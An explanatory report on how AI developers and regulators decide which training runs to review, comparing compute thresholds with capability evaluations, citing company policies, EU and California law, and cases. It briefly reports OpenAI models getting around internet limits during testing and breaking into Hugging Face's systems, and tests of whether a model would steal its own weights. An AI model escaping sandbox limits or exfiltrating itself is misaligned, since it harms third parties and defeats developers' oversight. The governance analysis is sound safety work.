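# Reviewing AI experiments before they run versus reviewing their results afterwards

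## What it means to review an AI experiment before or after it runs

Companies that develop advanced AI models train and retrain them constantly. Any training or fine-tuning of a model is an experiment, or run, whether it takes an afternoon on a few chips or several months in a data centre. Most runs pose no particular danger, but some produce a model that could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Examining every run in depth would be slow and expensive, so a developer needs a rule for choosing which ones get a risk review, in which people with some authority over the work consider whether and how it should go ahead.

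One kind of rule, an input trigger, requires review of an experiment because of something people know before it starts, such as the planned amount of computation, the data, the training method or the tools the model will have. For instance, a company might require its safety team to review any run above a certain size. The other kind, an output trigger, requires review of a model because of what tests show it can do, such as write working attacks on a web browser. An input trigger can stop a dangerous run before anyone has built anything, but the facts in a plan predict danger only loosely. An output trigger relies on much better evidence, but that evidence is available only after the model has been built.

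### From proposal to release

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Before training one, a team proposes what it wants to train and how, and a reviewer at this stage has only that plan to assess. The easiest part to check is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A reviewer can calculate this in advance, and some laws set thresholds in the same unit. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar filter inside companies, which lets models below a set number of FLOP skip testing for dangerous abilities unless they are specialised in a worrying way, such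 as being trained mainly on biological sequences.

Next, the team does test runs with small, cheap versions of the model to compare designs and estimate how the full-size model will perform. A review after these runs can draw on real results, but they come from a weaker model than the one people are worried about.

Pretraining is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers save snapshots as they go, and a reviewer could ask to test one halfway through, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark can be uninformative on a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. Developers can follow cruder signs throughout pretraining, such as how well the model predicts scientific text. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate further.

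Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks involve writing and running code, so the model may be acting on computers well before its training is over. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. A review at this stage comes before a run, like a review of a proposal, but it can also draw on the results of the previous run, because the reviewers already have a pretrained model to test.

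A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous or risk-relevant task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the AI company Anthropic had its models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with older models take days, while deeper tests of a model that may be close to dangerous take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and sometimes longer.

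Scores like these are of little use unless the developer has decided beforehand how much ability is too much. That level is a capability threshold, the point at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

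Internal use begins when a developer's own staff and systems start using a model before its public release, or instead of releasing it. For example, an engineer might have an unreleased model rewrite the company's training code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the first review that the company held at this point. For 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small group test the model and kept it out of the internal tools in which it could act on its own over many steps. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, which included replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a snapshot was ready.

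The last stage is release, to the public or to selected customers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that independent evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before deployment, through external interfaces. A review at this stage can still affect who gets access to a model. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview, largely because of its cyberattack abilities, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The company's formal scaling policy did not require that decision, so reviewers evidently don't have to wait for an official threshold to act.

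In practice the order is looser. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the company was still adjusting how it trained the model, and evaluations recur from pretraining onwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, simplifies the path to research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. Safeguards during research focus on keeping models in isolated environments. Those for internal deployment focus on close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

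### What a review can decide

A risk review can end in approval, approval with conditions, delay or refusal. Most frontier developers separate the people who assess models from those who build them, and some also separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision.

OpenAI's arrangement is fairly typical. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results and the plan for safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group that knows the evidence best therefore only advises, which matters when interpreting a company's claim that a model has passed its safety review. Under OpenAI's *Frontier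 Governance Framework*, from May 2026, approval can also cover continued development and internal use.

Conditions can be fairly mild, such as tighter limits on who may use the model or closer monitoring of what it does. Delay is more disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI paused because of a security incident involving its own models and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. Outright refusal is the rarest of these powers in written policies. Eight of the twelve policies that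 METR compared contain conditions for halting development.

### An ordinary plan and a dangerous model

Suppose a team wants to make its company's coding model better at fixing bugs in large programs. It proposes a reinforcement learning run that would use a fiftieth of the computation that went into the company's last flagship model. The training tasks are ordinary bug reports, and the model will work on isolated test machines. Nobody intends to teach it to hack, but the trained model turns out to be far better than its predecessors at breaking into computers.

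| Day | What happens | What a reviewer could know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team submits its proposal | The plan: modest compute, ordinary data, a familiar method, isolated machines |
| 1–20 | The model trains | Scores on bug repair climb faster than in earlier runs |
| 21 | Staff begin to use the model for everyday coding | The model is unusually good at its intended job |
| 28 | The cyberattack evaluation finishes | The model can break into hardened test systems without help |
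| 30 | Reviewers meet and restrict access | The same, with time to have checked the results |

A reviewer on day 0 would have approved this run, which seems reasonable given the facts available. A broader input trigger, such as one covering every run on coding tasks, could have caught it, but at a company that builds coding models it would also catch a large share of routine work. The reviewers on day 30 make the right decision on good evidence. But by then staff have been using the model for nine days, probably giving it access to company code, and it may have had the dangerous ability for much of its training. Anyone who stole a copy in that time would have the ability too.

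Mythos Preview is a real case with some of the same features. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have cyberattack skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A reviewer who searched the training plan for lessons in hacking would presumably have found nothing to object to. Testing the previous model, Opus 4.6, would not have given much warning either, since its success rate at developing attacks on its own was near zero.

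The real case is less stark than the invented one because Anthropic did see early signs during training that the model would be very capable in general, which led it to hold the 24-hour review. But the company could not tell from these general signs which ability to worry about. The review focused on whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside its systems. Most of the security testing that Carlini and colleagues describe took place in the month before the April announcement, after internal use had begun.

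### Why the timing of review matters more now

Reviewing proposals works best when people write them and there are not too many. Both conditions are becoming less common. Charnock and colleagues report that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate parts of their own AI research. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that a model doing this work needs extensive access to company code, training infrastructure and the computing power to run experiments. They warn that automated research could move fast enough to strain human oversight. If software agents can design and launch runs overnight, a committee that meets once a week provides little protection, and the company will have to turn at least some of its input triggers into automatic checks.

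The number of simultaneous experiments is a problem even without full automation. In the security incident mentioned above, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused a class of work in its research clusters and went through the workloads individually to decide which could safely resume. Some weeks later, a significant number were still waiting for security upgrades. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had in effect used an input trigger, since it focused on the workloads the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The wider monitoring that replaced it uses roughly 20% as much computation as the workloads it monitors, by OpenAI's estimate, so reviewers have to choose which runs to examine closely.

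Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney and colleagues. The gap has tended to shorten, but some models may never be released, and a review that waits for release would miss them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes an Anthropic model from August 2026 that the company intends only for internal use and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line.

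## Deciding what to check before an experiment runs

An input trigger needs a fact about the planned run, a threshold for that fact, a rule for what counts as one run, and a consequence. For example, a company might decide that any training above 10²⁴ FLOP, counting all earlier training of the same model, goes to the safety team before anyone allocates chips to it. Without the counting rule, a team could stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. The consequence is needed because otherwise the company would list its large runs but nobody would have to review them.

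Six kinds of fact are plausible candidates.

| Fact about the plan | Who can check it | How early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, or whoever supplies the chips | When the team fixes the size of the run | Better methods, and cheap runs on strong models |
| Effective compute (adjusted for better methods) | Mostly the developer's own researchers | After small test runs | Abilities that improve faster than the average |
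| Kind of data | Staff who can open the dataset | Once the team has chosen the data | Dangerous abilities that come from ordinary data |
| Training method and objective | Someone who can read the training code | Shortly before launch | Side effects of a harmless objective |
| Starting model | Any system that keeps track of saved models | When the team submits the job | Models that start from scratch |
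| Access to tools or networks | Security staff | Before launch, and during the run | Access that the model gains by itself |

Most of the law, and most of the published argument, is about training compute.

### Estimating compute from a plan

For an ordinary language model, the standard estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processes in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the model multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, so another 4.

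Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should include only the active parameters. For a planned model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A team has to settle both numbers before it can book the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies already have a strong financial reason to get this estimate right, because big runs use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A reviewer can also compare the estimate with the booking. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish this run in about 52 days. If the team has reserved them for 150 days, the plan probably leaves something out.

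The compute estimate is rough, but legal thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, so errors of a few per cent rarely matter. They do matter when a run is planned close to a threshold. For example, a run planned at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed 10²⁵ if it used about 5% more data.

### What the EU and California require

The example falls between two legal thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. Under Article 52, it must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. A company with a firm plan for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have to notify the Commission before training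 starts. It can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the example does not qualify. The statutory definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers a developer that has started training such a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis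 for the California Legislature. Legislators had considered covering some models below the compute threshold but dropped them, a change that an analysis for the California Assembly lists among those that addressed opponents' concerns.

Neither law makes a developer get permission before it trains. The lines they draw mainly determine which companies have to test, document and report, and don't guarantee that officials will hear about a dangerous run. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

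The law may soon cover more of the training process. In November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations for mandatory independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The compute threshold is also due for review, because the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its advice will matter outside California because SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

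### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of these compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is reliable, and their inaccuracies add up.

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds on practical grounds. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can't test the finished model or count its users until later. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the threshold while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model any less capable. Heim and Koessler also estimate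 that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so a high threshold would exempt most small companies and academics.

They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, along with a few precautions such as stronger security during training. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full assessment of the ecological risk only if it does.

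The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. She argues that compute is a poor guide to ability, because cleaner data, better architectures and further training after pretraining can all improve a model with little or no extra compute. She also argues that ability is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much safety work went into it. Cohere adds that a fixed threshold encourages developers to game the compute count and could distract regulators from harms that smaller models already cause.

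Cohere gives the example of Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Parameter counts alone exaggerate the gap, because Llama was trained on much more data, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The better model therefore used only about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Cohere's point. But Llama came out seven months later, and both models are below both legal thresholds. The example is good evidence that methods improve quickly, but weaker evidence that the most dangerous models at any one time will be among those trained with little compute.

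Defenders of compute lines rely on that distinction. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that small models sometimes beat large ones but that new abilities have consistently appeared first in the models with the most compute. It also argues that measuring dangerous abilities directly would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that have almost no chance of being dangerous, and that this would hurt start-ups more than a compute line does.

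This seems right as a reply to the proposal that governments should drop compute thresholds. It is less convincing for a review inside a single company, which could run cheap automated tests on all of its own models. The empirical claim that new dangers appear first in the largest runs has also become harder to defend since 2024.

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests, and estimated efficiency gains of about sixfold a year. If an ability costs C₀ today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it costs

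C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

With g = 6, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. The requirement will fall below 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. This time is fairly sensitive to g, and would be 25 months with g = 3 and 12 months with g = 10. At any of these rates, if a legislature takes two years to revise a threshold, the models it was meant for will usually have changed by then.

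Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

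Most new Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models in California. Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer, because its disclosure covers only "most" new models and the largest may have used more compute. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of them, although many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, according to the disclosure. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but normally only the final run counts towards the threshold. A developer can use enormous amounts of compute on experiments that lead to a better method, then use that method in a final run that looks modest.

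backslashN sees trouble here for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters and leave small ones alone, because the small ones may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. A reply from the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov is more cautious. If the worrying abilities first appeared at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, reproducing those abilities still takes 10²⁶. The relevant number is the cost of the particular dangerous ability, which nobody outside the companies knows.

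Lowering the compute threshold every year would bring more companies under review. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time, because training budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the presidential adviser David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks had a point about the number of companies, even though models below that threshold are becoming more dangerous. Regulators could also raise the threshold over time if they learn that models of a certain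 size are harmless and no longer need checking.

Some legislators have tried spending thresholds instead of compute thresholds. A Michigan bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, and sets no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Finance staff can check spending easily, but a fixed spending threshold goes out of date sooner than a compute threshold. The compute needed for a given ability falls over time, and the price of that ability falls even faster because chips also get cheaper.

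Effective compute deals with the problem more directly. Researchers train small models with an old method and a new one, and measure how many times more compute the old one needs to reach the same performance. They then multiply the planned compute by that factor. If the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example uses methods six times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

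Heim and Koessler agree that this tracks risk better than raw compute but think it is much harder to measure. A gain on small models may shrink or grow at full scale, and a method that helps a lot with code may do little for biology, so there is no single correct factor. Outsiders would also need to see the developer's most closely guarded research to check the measurement. It is a sensible trigger for a company to use internally, where reviewers can see the test runs, but it would be difficult to write into law.

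### Runs that a compute count misses

The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to split training into several runs. A team could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, give it to another team for 4 × 10²⁴ of further pretraining, and then spend 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. Each run is below the EU's threshold, but the model has received 1.6 × 10²⁵ in total. The remedy is to add up all the compute that went into the finished weights. A recital of the EU Act suggests this kind of cumulative count, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because developers fine-tune so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. That advice made more sense when fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total.

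Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is harder to deal with. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, but the student can inherit much of what made the teacher dangerous. The compute used to generate the training text may count toward the threshold, but the far larger amount used to train the teacher usually won't. A developer that can only access the teacher through a paid service may not know how much compute that was. Reason Foundation describes a state bill that covers some smaller models if they cost at least $5 million to build, which would include only expensive students.

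Even an accurate report of training compute can understate the capabilities of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier generates a trillion tokens of attempts at coding tasks and then learns from all of them. Generating the attempts takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes 6. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which adds only 9% to the compute used in pretraining. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On that basis, the model could perform like one trained with between 9 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

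Figures in Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), point the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index of general ability, while GPT-4o scored 127. Part of that gap probably comes from o1 reasoning at length before it answers, which pretraining loss also doesn't capture.

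A count of training compute excludes the computation used when people run the model. Transformer suggests that regulators could start to include it, but adding it to the total would achieve very little. The same 200-billion-parameter model uses 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem. A thousand attempts take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.002% of its training compute, but they could make the difference between failing to break into a system and succeeding. A sensible rule would set a separate limit, for example by requiring review before anyone gives a model more than a certain number of tokens or parallel copies for a single task. Evaluators would also need to test the model with as much computation as users will have.

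### Data, method, starting model and access

Compute measures the size of a run, and the other facts in a plan describe what kind of run it is. Of those other facts, governments have used data most. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflects the worry that a small specialist model could help someone design a pathogen. A rule based on data depends on an accurate description of the dataset, though, and a trillion-word collection of web pages contains plenty of biology that nobody deliberately included. It would also not have flagged Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability came from general improvement in coding.

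A trigger based on the training method or objective is closer to the lists of dangerous experiment types that biologists use. A company could require review for any run that rewards a model for finding security flaws, for persuading people or for avoiding detection by a monitor. Reviewers can read the reward code before launch, and software can search it for known warning signs. But neither check would have stopped the bug-fixing run described earlier, because its reward looked harmless.

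The starting model may be the most useful of these facts because it is so easy to check. Every saved model can carry an identifier, so a company's job system can immediately detect whether a new run builds on a model with known dangerous abilities. The rule can also cover distillation if it counts the teacher as a starting model. This check would catch many of the small runs that a compute threshold misses, such as a small fine-tune that removes a strong model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It can't help with a model trained from scratch, or with an ability that the starting model lacked. Once a company's standard model has dangerous abilities, the check will also flag nearly every experiment, and the company will need another fact, such as a new kind of reward, to narrow the list.

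Unlike the other items, limits on tool and network access are something staff can enforce as well as check. A training job without permission to use the internet shouldn't be able to reach it, whatever the researchers wrote in the proposal. But OpenAI's models got around such limits before they broke into Hugging Face, so a reviewer who approves a run because it is isolated is relying on the barriers to hold. Someone has to test whether they would hold against a capable model, and keep monitoring network traffic after the run begins.

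### Auditing the compute logs

All of these triggers depend on teams describing their runs accurately. Compute is the easiest part of the description to audit, because using chips creates records that the research team doesn't control. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a company with its own data centres has scheduling and power records.

An auditor would compare the 6ND estimate in a run's plan with a second estimate from the log, found by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the useful operations each performs per hour. In the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP example, the two should match if ten thousand chips ran for about 52 days. If the log shows 80 days, the hardware could have performed about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra 10²⁵ might come from crashes and restarts, chips sitting idle much of the time, or a second run that nobody reported. The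 auditor can ask for the saved models from that period and check whether their identifiers match the declared ones. Adding up the entries that share a starting model would expose a run that a team had split.

Logs record how much computation happened better than they record what it was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, designed a scheme for sorting a company's compute by purpose, assuming that companies will relabel their work to avoid a limit. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for their aim of slowing overall progress, but it would be a mistake in a risk review, because a dangerous fine-tune can take very little compute.

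The choice of auditor also matters. Heim and Koessler rely on cloud providers as independent witnesses, which doesn't work when the developer owns the data centre. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one alternative. The company has published figures on how it allocates its compute and plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators could trace a suspicious log entry to the training code and the resulting model, whereas a government that sees only compute totals would have to ask the company for an explanation.

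## Deciding which results should trigger a review

An auditor can confirm that a run used the planned amount of compute without knowing what the finished model can do. To find out, someone has to test the model, and the developer has to decide beforehand which results would call for a review. Unlike compute, dangerous ability has no standard unit, so a trigger based on test results depends on a series of judgements, and one bad judgement can let a dangerous model through.

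### Building the trigger

Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research is a good example, because the company has published a lot about it and METR has reviewed the company's conclusions twice.

Designers start with a way the model could cause serious harm. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes several. An authoritarian government could gain a self-reinforcing lead in AI, and then in military and surveillance technology. Models with dangerous goals could exploit the access they need to do research. Faster AI progress would also bring most other AI risks sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

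The designers then name the ability that this harm depends on. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it is the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because models are probably strongest there and it is easier to measure. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought AI research would likely give the earliest warning, but wanted Anthropic to support this claim by comparing early signs of automation across fields.

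Evaluators test models on small tasks that resemble parts of a research job, because nobody can hand a model an entire research department and wait a year for the results. Anthropic has had models fix software bugs, speed up machine-learning code, train small models and attempt scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. Automatic grading requires a clear measure of success, so tests like these tend to leave out the parts of research that are harder to define, such as deciding which idea deserves a month of work.

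Each test needs a threshold score. Some are rule-out thresholds, meaning a model that scores lower probably lacks the ability, but one that scores higher may or may not have it. One of Anthropic's research tests had a rule-out threshold of 0.6 for matching an entry-level researcher. The test's designer chose that figure by judgement.

Other thresholds come from experiments with people. In an Anthropic trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, participants with only the internet scored 25%, and participants with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. That was 2.53 times as much, below the company's threshold of 2.8 times. But the 63% had a reported margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the ratio could have been from about 2 to 3, even if the 25% was exact. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the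 need for them.

The developer also has to define the level of ability that these scores are supposed to detect. Anthropic will consider its AI research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

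Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling its speed has a larger effect than it might seem. If effective compute normally grows by a factor b each year, then at s times the normal speed it grows by

growth in one year = bˢ

In Anthropic's example, compute increases 3-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, so b = 9. At double speed, growth in a year would be 9² = 81-fold. Doubling every researcher's output might not achieve this, because researchers may still have to wait for chips.

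Before scoring the model, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. They write good prompts, supply tools, allow plenty of time and sometimes train the model further. A model that refuses a task, or lacks a tool it would have in real use, will look weaker than it is.

Finally, someone has to rule on the result. Anthropic does this itself, although senior executives, the board and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

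### Why ability is better evidence than compute

A test can detect an ability whatever its source, including sources that a compute count misses. For example, Anthropic has an unreleased internal model from August 2026 that it calls Model 2. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a gap that thezvi equates to about a month of normal progress. But on CoBench, an Anthropic test in which models look for the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A reviewer who knew only Model 2's general ability or effective compute would probably have expected a minor upgrade.

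Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that legislation cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

Ability is still only part of risk. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic broke down the risk from a model's own misbehaviour roughly as follows, by thezvi's account:

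expected harm = P × H × U

P is the probability that the harmful behaviour occurs, H is the harm it would do, and U is the fraction that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is useful for seeing what a capability evaluation misses, even though thezvi fairly objects that nobody knows how to measure these quantities. A reviewer learns most about H from such evaluations and very little about U. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and someone switches it off, U rises from 0.01 to 1 and expected harm rises a hundredfold, while every evaluation score stays the same.

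The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that, according to thezvi, lasted almost a year and involved roughly 50,000 people. The filters didn't apply to the traffic because it was labeled for internal use. Anthropic was mainly worried that there might be other mistakes of the same kind.

P depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. To assess the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had to consider the models' goals and behaviour. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, considers means, motive and opportunity, while a capability evaluation covers only means.

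Some thresholds now depend on a model's opportunity to cause harm as well as its capabilities. One in Anthropic's policy applies to models with only a moderate capacity for subterfuge if people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross this threshold by changing a model's permissions, without further training. An output trigger that fires only when a new model finishes training would miss this change.

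### February 2026: the tests run out

A test is saturated when models score too highly on it for the results to distinguish between them or rule out an ability. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests for automated research were saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 reached or approached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set, and in another it scored 0.613, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. It had room to improve on a set of 45 hard software problems, solving about 21 on average, but fixing bugs is very different from running a research programme.

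Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

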